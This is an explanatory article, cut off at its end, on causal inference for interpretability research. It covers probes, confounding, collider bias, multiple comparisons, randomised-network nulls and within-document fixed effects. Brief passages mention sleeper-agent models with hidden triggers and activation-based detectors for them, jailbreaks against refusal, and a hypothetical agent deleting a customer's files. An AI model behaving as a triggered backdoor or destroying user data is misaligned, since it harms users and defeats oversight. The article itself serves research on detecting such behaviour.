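# Observational designs and natural experiments for studying the internals of AI models

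## What does it mean to study a model without intervening, and when is that necessary?

In an observational study of a neural network, researchers record the numbers the network computes while it runs and relate them to its output, without altering the computation. Such studies are part of interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Interpretability researchers usually test a causal claim by overwriting some internal quantity, letting the rest of the computation proceed, and checking whether the output changes. Sometimes this is impossible or would take too many resources, and they have to infer causes from observation alone, a problem other sciences have had for much longer.

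*Natural Experiments*, a review by Craig, Katikireddi and colleagues (2017), defines a natural experiment as any event outside the researcher's control that divides a population into exposed and unexposed groups. A well-known example from public health is Sri Lanka's 1995 ban on importing pesticides that people commonly used in suicide, after which suicides by self-poisoning fell by half. Craig and colleagues treat the fall as good evidence that the ban had an effect, because it was specific to Sri Lanka, other methods of suicide barely rose to offset it, and neither changes in death recording nor wider social trends could account for it. Some researchers use the term only for events that assign exposure as if at random. This narrower sense is the useful one for neural networks, whose training produces such events. For instance, *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) compares word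 fragments that just made it into a model's vocabulary with fragments that just missed.

### From tokens to activations

A large language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. It splits the input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each one. Most current models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention module moves information between positions, so that the vector at "she" can take up something from the vector at "nurse". A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both modules add their result to the existing vector instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of layer $\ell$, with normalisation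 steps left out, as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The vectors $h_\ell$, one for each layer and token position, are called activations. So are the intermediate outputs of smaller components, such as a single neuron or a single attention head (one of several units that work in parallel inside an attention module). After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then turns the logits into probabilities. A sampling procedure draws the next token and adds it to the input, and the model runs again. Each run through the layers is called a forward pass.

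Anyone who holds the model's weights can record all of this, but interpreting it is harder because the entries of an activation are unlabeled. Researchers look for features, which are directions in activation space that they take to represent one property of the text or of the model's state. A common way to find one is to train a probe, a simple classifier $\hat y = g(Wh + b)$ that predicts the property from the activation $h$. A probe doesn't change the model's computation, and its success shows only that the information can be extracted from the activation. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) warns that probes can pick up correlations that the network itself doesn't use.

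The other standard tools change the run. Ablation removes a component's activation, often by setting it to zero or to an average value. Activation patching replaces it with the activation that the same component had on another input. Steering adds a chosen direction $v$ at some strength $\alpha$, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$. For ablation and patching, Barez and colleagues define the effect of a set of components $S$ on an input $x$ as

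$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big),$$

where $f$ is the model, $\tilde h_S$ is the replacement activation and $M$ is some score of the output, such as the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one.

### Three levels of causal claim

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies his scheme to refusal, in which a model declines a request. In the table, $y$ records whether the model refuses, $h$ is its activation at some layer, and $do(h := \tilde h)$ means that a researcher sets that activation to $\tilde h$. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse.

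| Level | Question about refusal | Quantity | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations go together with refusal? | $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$ | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer represents or computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does overwriting them change the rate of refusal? | $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$ against $p(y)$ | An edit here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
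| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where a jailbreak worked, what change would have led to refusal? | $y_{h \leftarrow \tilde h}(x_0)$ | In this forward pass, that change would have led to refusal | The same change would work on other prompts |

Without added assumptions, evidence from one level does not settle a question on a higher one. A natural experiment adds an assumption about how the exposure came about, for instance that it was random. With that assumption, comparing records can answer an interventional question. The answer is only as reliable as the assumption, so much of the work in an observational study goes into defending that assumption.

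Interpretability papers often fail to distinguish the levels. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and found that roughly half were worded in a way that could suggest more than the method supported. The count depends on how literally one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", and they attribute the problem more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings.

The step from intervention to counterfactual is easy to miss in a machine that one can simply run again. Suppose a researcher edits an activation and the model writes a different answer. The edit may be responsible, or the sampling procedure may have drawn different random numbers. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, separate the two by writing the token at position $t$ as

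$$w_t = \arg\max_{w}\,\big[\,\mathrm{logit}_t(w) + U_t(w)\,\big],$$

where all the randomness sits in the noise terms $U_t(w)$. From an observed text they infer noise that could have produced it, hold that noise fixed, and generate the text again from the edited model. The result depends on this account of how sampling works, and another account could give the same probabilities and different counterfactuals. A laboratory that stored its random numbers, or that always took the highest-scoring token, would not need to infer anything at this step.

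### Potential outcomes, and why a network is an odd patient

The exact quantity a study sets out to measure is its estimand. For causal questions, statisticians usually define it through potential outcomes. Each unit $i$, which may be a patient, a prompt or a training document, has an outcome $Y_i(1)$ that it would show with the treatment and an outcome $Y_i(0)$ that it would show without. The average effect of the treatment is

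$$\tau = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)\,\big].$$

A patient either takes the drug or does not, so one of the two outcomes is always missing. Researchers therefore compare treated with untreated units. The comparison gives $\tau$ if the two groups are exchangeable, meaning that they would have had the same average outcome under the same treatment. Random assignment ensures this, but a confounder can make the groups differ. For example, an early layer may represent that a prompt is about weapons, and this may both raise a later activation and separately make the model refuse. The later activation then predicts refusal without contributing to it.

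Whether this difficulty arises with neural networks depends on the treatment. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that one can run the same sentence through a model under both conditions and observe both outcomes. If that were always possible, there would be little reason to borrow methods from epidemiology.

### Changing nothing, the input, or the activations

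Studying a model "without intervening" can mean changing nothing and analyzing texts and activations as they occur, or it can mean rewriting the prompt without editing the resulting activations. Neither approach directly alters the model's internals, but rewriting the prompt is an experiment.

Vig and colleagues show what such an experiment can and cannot establish. In their worked example, the model continued "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4% of the time, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the probabilities became 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. They define the total effect of the edit as the proportional change in the ratio, $13.1/0.14 - 1 \approx 92.6$. Only that word differs between the two runs, so it caused the change.

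The total effect does not show which components carried it, however many sentences are tested. The new word alters activations throughout the network, at its own position and at later ones, so recordings of the two runs will differ in many places. Some of these differences matter for the pronoun and others may not. To tell them apart, Vig and colleagues measured an indirect effect by keeping the original sentence and setting one component to the value it took in the altered sentence. On another set of sentences, where the edit swapped "she" for "he", they found that intervening on 10 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, was enough to match the effect of intervening on all of them.

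The two sentences about the nurse and the man are a constructed pair, which is a matched pair written for the comparison. Constructed pairs support causal claims about the input, such as that changing a word changes the output or a particular activation, but they don't show whether that activation affects the output.

A found pair is two existing texts that match on everything measured except the property under study. Because nobody assigned the property, even a claim about the input's effect must assume that the texts don't differ in some unmeasured way that matters. Found pairs are therefore weaker evidence about the input's effect than pairs in which the property was assigned, and they are no better at singling out a component. They are useful because they come from text that a model actually receives.

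### When editing activations is impractical

Sometimes the treatment a researcher wants to study has already happened. A model goes through its training data once, in one order, and a researcher may want to know whether it can predict a certain passage because it trained on it. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) estimates the difference between two log-probabilities for the passage at a given point in training: the one the model assigns after training on the passage, and the one it would have assigned otherwise. Researchers can measure the first, but the second belongs to a training run that never took place. Editing an activation can't produce it, because the treatment was an update to the weights. Researchers could train many models with and without the passage, but that is expensive, and as Lesci and colleagues note, the average over such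 runs describes the architecture rather than the particular model. They instead used saved checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models, and needed only the models' performance on a sample of passages at successive stages of training.

Stored logs raise a similar difficulty on a smaller scale. Craig and colleagues observe that natural-experiment studies often rely on records collected for other purposes, and the logs of a deployed AI system are such records. Suppose an AI agent deleted a customer's files after forty steps of browsing and running commands. If the transcript and the weights survive, a researcher can feed the same text back through the model and recover the activations, which is still pure observation. But an edit at step five may lead the agent to a different command at step six, and the log won't contain the reply to that command. The researcher can't get the reply by rerunning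 the task either, because the web pages have since changed and the files are gone. If the operator kept only the text and some probe scores, and has retired the model, those scores are the only remaining evidence of its internals.

People outside the company that built a model often lack its weights. Users of ChatGPT or Claude can vary the prompt and read the answer, but the model is a black box to them. Barez and colleagues call this behavioural interpretability. Unlike the other obstacles, lack of access rules out recording activations as well as editing them. Researchers can still construct prompts and compare outputs, but they can't make claims about internals until the developer releases recordings or grants access.

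Even with complete access to a model, patching every component can take too long, because each component needs a separate forward pass at every token position. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron positions for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters. At a thousand forward passes a second, patching them all would take about a month, and a study of a behaviour needs many prompts.

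Attribution patching is a shortcut that estimates all the effects for a pair of prompts from two forward passes and one backward pass, by multiplying each component's change in activation by the gradient of the output score. It edits no activations but estimates the same interventional quantity as patching, so it is neither clearly observational nor clearly interventional. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) report in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that these estimates can be far from the exact effects. They patch a small sample exactly and use the errors they find to correct the remaining estimates. On single prompts, this cut the error by up to 26% compared with using the same computation to check the largest estimates. For average effects on a factual-completion task, it removed 75% to 79% of the error, though they project that the initial computation is recouped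 only in analyses of thousands of prompts.

So scale limits how many interventions researchers can run, but that limit loosens each year. It is more a reason to choose interventions carefully than to give them up. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) takes this approach. It selects features from naturally generated reasoning traces, a step it describes as observational, and bases its causal claims on the activation edits that follow.

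Finally, an edit can destroy or distort the behaviour it was meant to explain. This risk is greatest for behaviour that unfolds over a long text. Barez and colleagues point out that most methods for tracing a computation explain the choice of one token, whereas a deception or a plan may take hundreds. If an edit near the start changes the subject, the deception never happens, and the researcher learns little about how it would have worked. Even a modest edit can affect unrelated behaviour. Ravfogel and colleagues compared texts from before and after several common kinds of intervention, holding the sampling noise fixed, in models including GPT-2 XL and Llama 3 8B. They found that edits aimed at gender also altered completions that had nothing to do with gender. Setting an activation to zero can also give the rest of the network an input unlike those it normally gets, according to *The Quest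 for the Right Mediator* (2024), because a neuron's usual value may be far from zero. Recording activations without changing them avoids these disturbances, but it leaves any confounders in place.

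## Why is an activation that predicts a behaviour not thereby its cause?

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a certain feature makes a language model hedge, that is, qualify its statements with words such as "arguably". The researcher collects 1,000 documents from the model, half legal texts and half chat messages. The feature is active in 80% of the legal documents and 20% of the chats. The model hedges in 60% of the legal documents and 10% of the chats, and within each genre it hedges equally often whether or not the feature is active.

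| | Feature active | Feature inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 240 of 400 hedge (60%) | 60 of 100 hedge (60%) |
| Chat | 10 of 100 hedge (10%) | 40 of 400 hedge (10%) |
| All | 250 of 500 hedge (50%) | 100 of 500 hedge (20%) |

Across all documents, hedging is 30 percentage points more common when the feature is active, although the feature has no effect on it. Legal documents make up 80% of the documents where the feature is active, but only 20% of the rest. Since legal documents hedge 50 points more often, this 60-point difference in genre accounts for the whole gap (0.6 × 50 = 30 points). More data would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong conclusion that the feature causes hedging. With 1,000 documents, the gap is already about ten standard errors from zero.

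Genre is a confounder here, a shared upstream cause of the activation and the behaviour. A researcher who has recorded it can compare documents within each genre $g$ and average the differences. With $A$ for the feature and $Y$ for hedging,

$$\sum_g P(g)\,\big[P(Y{=}1 \mid A{=}1, g) - P(Y{=}1 \mid A{=}0, g)\big] = \tfrac12(0.60-0.60) + \tfrac12(0.10-0.10) = 0.$$

Often nobody has recorded the confounder or even named it, and then this adjustment is impossible.

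In *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations* (2024), Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues examined whether topic confounds attempts to locate the source of toxic language inside a model. Some topics attract more toxic language than others, so a component that responds to politics can look like one that produces insults. They recorded MLP activations in two models, Bloomz 1B7 and Phi-3-mini, sorted the prompts into three topic clusters, and reweighted the data to remove the influence of topic. After the adjustment, responsibility for toxic answers was spread over more of the MLPs, especially in Bloomz. The evidence is preliminary because three clusters describe topic crudely, the share of toxic answers differed little between them (6.6% to 8.7% in Bloomz), and the researchers left switching off the identified components to later work.

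### Information that the model never uses

An activation can also predict a behaviour because it contains relevant information that no later component uses. What an early layer adds to the vector stays there until something cancels it. Barez and colleagues describe such information as left over from earlier processing. The projection $h \cdot v$ may therefore predict the output very well even though $f(h + \alpha v) = f(h)$ for every $\alpha$. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that sentence representations can encode linguistic properties that the model's task does not require.

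An activation that predicts a behaviour without causing it can still be used to detect that behaviour. Barez and colleagues discuss detectors for "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger, such as the year 2024, appears in the prompt. One team built a detector from the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of short exchanges, for instance ones in which the assistant answers yes when asked if it is doing something dangerous and ones in which it answers no. The detector's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random triggered input higher than a random ordinary one, was above 99%. Someone who wants to remove the behaviour, however, needs to know what causes it.

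Sometimes the activation is an effect of the behaviour. Each token a model generates becomes part of its input, so an activation recorded after the first "arguably" may reflect hedging that is already in the text. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, avoids this problem by recording activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has generated anything.

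### Properties of the text that travel with the label

Kazei's main concern is a different problem. Researchers often train probes to predict whether a model will answer a factual question correctly. If the questions mix easy older facts with events after the model's training cutoff, "correct" means nearly the same as "before the cutoff", and a probe may predict correctness just by detecting that a question mentions 2025. Kazei added obscure older facts, which the models had probably seen but often got wrong. He then compared each probe with classifiers that used only features of the question, such as its wording, length, subject and expected difficulty.

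On Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, the activations improved the prediction of correctness by 2.4 percentage points over the best of these classifiers. On the obscure facts alone, they did 2.5 points worse, and both differences are within the noise. The activations helped more in telling refusals from wrong answers, adding 7.4 points on Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B. On a third model, Llama 3.2 3B, they added 21 to 25 points to the prediction of correctness on two other sets of questions. The problem depends on the model and the property, and it can't be detected from a probe's raw accuracy.

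Even properties as crude as length can predict as well as a probe does. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a rule based on length outscored two probes in all 20 runs. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that ten features of the visible answer matched or beat probes in the usual setting, where the model generates its own text. The same paper also describes a task in which the visible answer alone doesn't help. An ant moves around a grid, and the wrong end positions are made by reshuffling the right ones among items, so a classifier given only the proposed position scores 0.500, which is chance. On this task the probe scored 0.70 for short paths and 0.58 for paths too long for the model to track.

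Beating a text baseline shows only that the activation makes some information easier to extract than the chosen text features do. The activation at the end of a prompt is computed from the prompt, so a good enough predictor that uses the text could always match it.

### Which transcripts get studied

The choice of transcripts can create a correlation that does not exist in the model's full traffic. For example, a probe might raise an alarm in 100 of 1,000 conversations, and users might independently report a false answer in 100, so that both happen in 10. If the company stores only conversations in which at least one of the two happened, it keeps 190. Of the stored conversations with an alarm, 10% contain a reported false answer. All of those without an alarm contain one, because otherwise the company would not have kept them. A researcher who sees only the stored conversations would conclude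 that the feature behind the alarm protects against false answers.

Statisticians call a variable like storage, which depends on both quantities under study, a collider. Adjusting for genre does not remove the bias from studying only stored conversations. The simplest protection is to also store a random sample of all conversations, regardless of probe readings or user reports.

Selection can also narrow the question without creating a false correlation. Kazei's comparison of refusals with wrong answers leaves out the 235 questions that Qwen3-1.7B answered correctly, so it describes only questions the model did not answer correctly. All 147 refusals also concerned events after the cutoff, so Kazei included a version of the comparison restricted to post-cutoff questions, where the cutoff alone could not separate the two groups.

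### Chance, after a long search

When a researcher tests many components, some will correlate with the behaviour by chance. If $m$ components have no relation to the behaviour and each is tested at significance level $\alpha$, the expected number of false positives is $m\alpha$. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) gives the example of 60 tests at 0.05, with three expected false positives. At the same level, the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small would yield about seven. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, may supply tens of thousands of candidate features. Testing 20,000 of them would yield an expected 1,000 false positives.

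The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. The researcher chooses the share they will tolerate, $q$, sorts the p-values from the $m$ tests from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which $p_{(k)} \le kq/m$, and keeps the first $k$ results. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) proposes another method, knockoffs, which are synthetic copies of the features that preserve their correlations with one another but have no link of their own to the label. A feature counts as a finding only if it clearly outperforms its copy.

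Picking the best result has a similar effect even without a significance test. Kazei compares the probe's best result across 29 layers with the best of only four text baselines, and notes that this would put the probe slightly ahead even if the activations added nothing.

All these corrections assume that the individual p-values are right, but they are often wrong because neighbouring measurements are too similar. Neuroscientists face this problem when they relate brain activity to an animal's movements, because both drift slowly. *INTENSE* (2026), a method for finding neurons that respond to particular behaviours, checks its false-positive rate by pairing one mouse's neural activity with the behaviour of another mouse recorded on the same day. Any neuron that still seems to respond is a false positive. An interpretability researcher could likewise pair the activations from one transcript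 with the labels from another.

### Why "adjust for everything upstream" fails

Adjusting for genre worked because each genre contained documents with the feature and documents without it. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, state the two conditions that such an adjustment needs. For a treatment $A$ and a description $X$ of each case, they are

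$$\big(Y(0), Y(1)\big) \perp A \mid X \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0 < P(A{=}1 \mid X) < 1.$$

Unconfoundedness means that treatment is as good as random among cases with the same description. Overlap means that cases with any given description could receive either treatment. A richer description usually makes unconfoundedness more believable, but it makes overlap less believable because it comes closer to predicting the treatment.

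This conflict is most extreme in a neural network. Everything in the prompt that could influence a component in layer $\ell$ has to pass through the previous layer, which a researcher can record completely. Let $H$ be that layer's activations at every token position up to the current one. Adjusting for $H$ would remove every upstream confounder, including those the researcher hasn't identified. But the component's output is a fixed function of $H$, so $P(A{=}1 \mid H)$ is always 0 or 1. No dataset of recordings, however large, contains two inputs with the same $H$ and different values of $A$. Patching could produce such a case, because it overwrites $A$ without changing $H$.

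Regression software may still return a coefficient for $A$. If $A$ is a linear function of $H$, a linear regression on both cannot separate their coefficients. If $A$ is a nonlinear function of $H$, the regression can estimate a coefficient for $A$, but only from the part of $A$ that a linear function of $H$ does not fit. The estimate then depends on the assumed shape of the relationship between $H$ and the behaviour.

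Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, study a related problem: whether a polite email gets a faster reply than a rude one. The topic may affect both tone and reply time. Adjusting for the full text would remove this confounding, but the full text also determines whether the email is polite. They therefore reduce each text to two predictions, the expected reply time if the email is polite and if it is rude, and adjust for both. This keeps information about confounders and discards information that only indicates the tone.

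The method relies on three assumptions. The text must contain every common cause, readers must perceive the tone that the writer intended, and the parts of the text that other properties helped to shape must not reveal the tone with certainty. In a network, the corresponding requirement is that something in the input changes the component's activation without affecting the behaviour by another path. That is hard to defend when thousands of components take the same vector as input.

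Fotouhi and colleagues acknowledge that overlap may fail in their study, because the prompt determines the activations. They compressed prompts and activations to 25 dimensions each to make different prompts more likely to produce similar activations. Overlap is also more plausible when the part of a representation under study has few dimensions, according to *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021). Compression makes the calculation possible, but the discarded information can still confound the result.

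D'Amour and colleagues offer a check on any proposed description $X$. If the probability of treatment (here, the feature being active) always lies between $\eta$ and $1-\eta$, no classifier can predict the treatment from $X$ with accuracy above $1-\eta$. So if a classifier can predict with 99% accuracy from $X$ whether the feature is active, $\eta$ is at most 0.01, and the estimate may depend heavily on a few unusual documents.

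A researcher therefore has to adjust for something coarser than $H$, such as genre, topic or length, and assume that nothing else drives both the activation and the behaviour. Adjusting for genre is enough in the legal-and-chat example by construction, but real legal documents include contracts and court briefs, which may differ in both the feature and hedging. Finer categories reduce that risk, but if each category contains only one document, there is nothing left to compare. The data do not determine how fine the categories should be, although a sensitivity analysis can show how strong an omitted confounder would have to be to overturn the result.

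### The dead salmon and the random network

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran an analysis that was standard at the time. The analysis identified brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of regions tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem and a deeper one.

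The paper's demonstration uses BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, with random instead of trained weights. The experiment feeds the network 300 sentences from film reviews, averages the activations over each sentence, and correlates the main directions of variation in every layer with whether the review is positive. Some correlations reach p < 0.05, and a simple probe predicts sentiment better than chance, even though the network has learned nothing. The correlations are easy to dismiss because the experiment deliberately omits the correction for multiple comparisons, which, according to the paper, they would probably not survive.

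The probe's success has another source. A random network still turns different words into different vectors, so a probe can learn which vectors go with praise. For this harder case the paper proposes a randomised-network null, which applies the same analysis to $B$ copies of the network with random weights. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the score on the trained network and $T_b$ the score on copy $b$, the p-value is

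$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

Probes for sentiment beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but a test using 100 random copies could not distinguish them from probes on those copies at any layer. The trained model's advantage over the copies grew in later layers, so a larger study might find a difference. For parts of speech, the test found a difference only in the middle layers.

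A third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m. The null kept the trained embeddings, the vectors the model looks up for each token, and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the final trained layers did significantly better than the random ones. This null tests whether the trained layers add anything to the embeddings. Randomising every weight tests instead whether training contributed at all, and shuffling the labels tests only whether the result could be due to chance.

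With 100 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01, which is too large for a search over many components. Dividing the 0.05 threshold by the 144 heads of GPT-2 small would require at least 2,879 copies. Comparing the best head in the trained network with the best head in each random copy requires fewer, because the null distribution then accounts for the search.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of check on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They had a language model explain each sampled feature, then tested how well the explanation identified the tokens on which the feature was active. In the larger Pythia models, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. The range of tokens that features responded to did differ. In later layers,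 features in trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in random models mostly still responded to one or a few.

When a result beats the randomised-network null, training must have contributed to it, because the architecture, the input and the method of analysis cannot fully explain it. The feature may still not cause the behaviour. A trained model probably separates legal text from chat better than a random one does, so the feature in the opening example could pass the test without affecting hedging. A feature that fails the test may also still matter. Much information about parts of speech is already in the embeddings and survives random layers, and the trained model may well rely on it. Ablation can test whether it does, though this is harder when several pathways can each produce the behaviour.

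### Control tasks for probes

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this with a control task, in which every word is given a random part-of-speech tag that it keeps in every sentence. Nothing about language predicts these tags, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

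On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the second could have reached its score largely by memorising. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4), perhaps because individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer.

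The control works only if success on random tags reflects the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this. Its method, which prompts a language model to do the tagging instead of training a separate classifier, reached 74.48% on a control task. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, that score made it the least selective method in the comparison, a result that contradicted the paper's other evidence. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to suspect that the probe has learned the task by itself, but it doesn't prove it.

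More recent controls target a particular confounder. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone does not explain their success.

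The same kind of shuffle would expose the false effect in the legal-and-chat example. If the researcher shuffles the hedging labels across all 1,000 documents, the gap between documents with and without the feature falls to around zero, so the observed gap of 30 points looks like a real effect. If they shuffle the labels within each genre, the gap stays at around 30 points, so the observed gap is about what genre alone would produce. But the researcher must already suspect that genre matters to choose the second shuffle.

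## What do comparisons within one document or transcript rule out?

In the legal-and-chat example, a researcher had to suspect that genre mattered and record it before adjusting for it. A within-document contrast, which compares passages of the same document or transcript, rules out genre as an explanation without either step. The whole of a contract is legal text, so genre can't explain why the model hedges more in one clause than in the next. The same is true of the author, the user, the instructions at the top of a conversation, and any other influence that stays constant throughout, including influences nobody has thought of.

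### Subtracting each document's mean

The standard way to make this comparison is a fixed-effects regression. Let $a_{it}$ be the activation at position $t$ of document $i$, reduced to one number such as its projection on a feature. Let $y_{it}$ be the outcome there, such as the logit of a hedging word. Suppose that

$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \beta a_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}.$$

The constant $\alpha_i$ holds the combined effect of everything that does not change within document $i$, and $\beta$ is the slope the researcher wants. Averaging over the positions in the document gives

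$$\bar y_i = \alpha_i + \beta \bar a_i + \bar\varepsilon_i,$$

and subtracting this from the first equation removes the constant:

$$y_{it} - \bar y_i = \beta\,(a_{it} - \bar a_i) + (\varepsilon_{it} - \bar\varepsilon_i).$$

Least squares on these deviations gives the fixed-effects estimator,

$$\hat\beta = \frac{\sum_i\sum_t (a_{it}-\bar a_i)(y_{it}-\bar y_i)}{\sum_i\sum_t (a_{it}-\bar a_i)^2}.$$

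Two tiny documents show how much the subtraction can matter.

| | Activations | Outcomes | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document A | 1, 2, 3 | 10, 11, 12 | +1 |
| Document B | 5, 6, 7 | 2, 3, 4 | +1 |
| All six points pooled | | | −1.57 |

Within each document, the outcome rises by one when the activation rises by one, so the slope is 1. But document B's activations are all higher than document A's and its outcomes are all lower, and the line through the two documents' averages has a slope of (3 − 11)/(6 − 2) = −2. The pooled slope is an average of the within-document and between-document slopes, weighted by how much of the squared variation in the activations lies within documents (4/28) and between them (24/28). It is therefore (4 × 1 + 24 × (−2))/28 ≈ −1.57.

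The within-document estimate therefore discards six-sevenths of the variation in the activations. A document in which the activation never changes contributes nothing to the estimate, and the method can't estimate the effect of a property that stays constant within every document.

The equation also assumes that $\beta$ is the same in every document and that the error at each position is unrelated to the activation at every position in the document, including later ones. If $\beta$ differs between documents, the estimate is an average that gives most weight to documents where the activation varies most. Confounders that change along the text violate the second assumption. For example, a contract's liability clause may both activate a feature and call for hedging, while its list of definitions does neither.

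### One sentence, two models

The same subtraction works for any group with a shared constant, such as sentences from one book. Nik Khah (2026) used it in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* to ask whether a model's loss on a sentence depends on how often the sentence appeared in the model's training data. Loss here is the average negative log-probability per token, so a sentence the model predicts well has a low loss. Famous or simple sentences may have a low loss for reasons unrelated to how many copies the model trained on.

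To hold the sentence fixed, Nik Khah passed each one through models from two families, OLMo-2 and Pythia, whose training data are public. A search index gave the exact number of copies in each family's data. For a sentence $s$, the two quantities to relate are

$$\Delta L_s = L_s^{\text{OLMo}} - L_s^{\text{Pythia}}, \qquad \Delta C_s = \log(1+n_s^{\text{OLMo}}) - \log(1+n_s^{\text{Pythia}}),$$

where $L$ is the loss and $n$ the number of copies. If exposure lowers loss, $\Delta L_s$ should fall as $\Delta C_s$ rises. The sentence's length and fluency cancel in $\Delta L_s$, as far as they affect both families equally. The families split text into tokens differently, and the subtraction doesn't remove that difference.

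The sample was 747 sentences of 10 to 16 words from the middle of six novels, including *Moby Dick* and *Dracula*. The numbers of copies in the two training sets were only weakly related (rank correlation 0.15), but most of the difference was between whole books rather than between sentences in the same book, which reintroduces a confounder. If Melville's prose is easier to predict for OLMo-2 than for Pythia for some unrelated reason, and OLMo-2's training data also contain relatively more copies of *Moby Dick*, exposure will seem to lower loss even if it has no effect.

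Nik Khah therefore subtracted each book's mean from both exposure and the loss difference before correlating them. For the models with about 7 billion parameters, the within-book rank correlation was −0.084. Shuffling the loss differences within each book 5,000 times gave p = 0.016. For the larger pair, with 12 and 13 billion parameters, the correlation was −0.065 (p = 0.067). Exposure thus explains less than 1% of the variation in the loss difference.

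Between the six books, the correlation was −0.94 for the smaller pair of models and −0.49 for the larger pair. A pooled analysis would have mixed this between-book correlation with the within-book one. Nik Khah suspects that the between-book pattern mostly reflects how well each family predicts each author, because memorisation usually grows with model size and this correlation did not grow. The evidence for this is weak, since there were only six books and, on the sentences that allowed a direct comparison, the 95% interval for the change between sizes ran from −0.63 to +0.74.

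The paper also tests the common shortcut of changing one word of a training sentence and treating the result as a sentence the model has never seen. At every model size, the original had a lower loss in at least 92% of the 92 pairs, by a median of about 0.4 nats per token, which makes each token about 1.5 times as probable on average. But the gap was the same, within noise, whether the original had appeared once or a hundred times. The gap therefore measures how well the author's word fits the sentence, which the edit also changes. Jane Austen wrote "quite a week", and a model that has trained on a lot of English would prefer that to "rather a week" without having memorised the line. The gap clearly grew with model size only for twelve famous lines, which had a median of about 1,200 copies.

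Nik Khah measured loss and recorded no activations. Centring on the group and shuffling within it can be applied directly to a single model's activations. Subtracting one model's activations from another's doesn't work directly, because the coordinates of one model's activations don't correspond to the other's. A researcher would first have to reduce both sets of activations to a common quantity.

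### Drivers as their own controls

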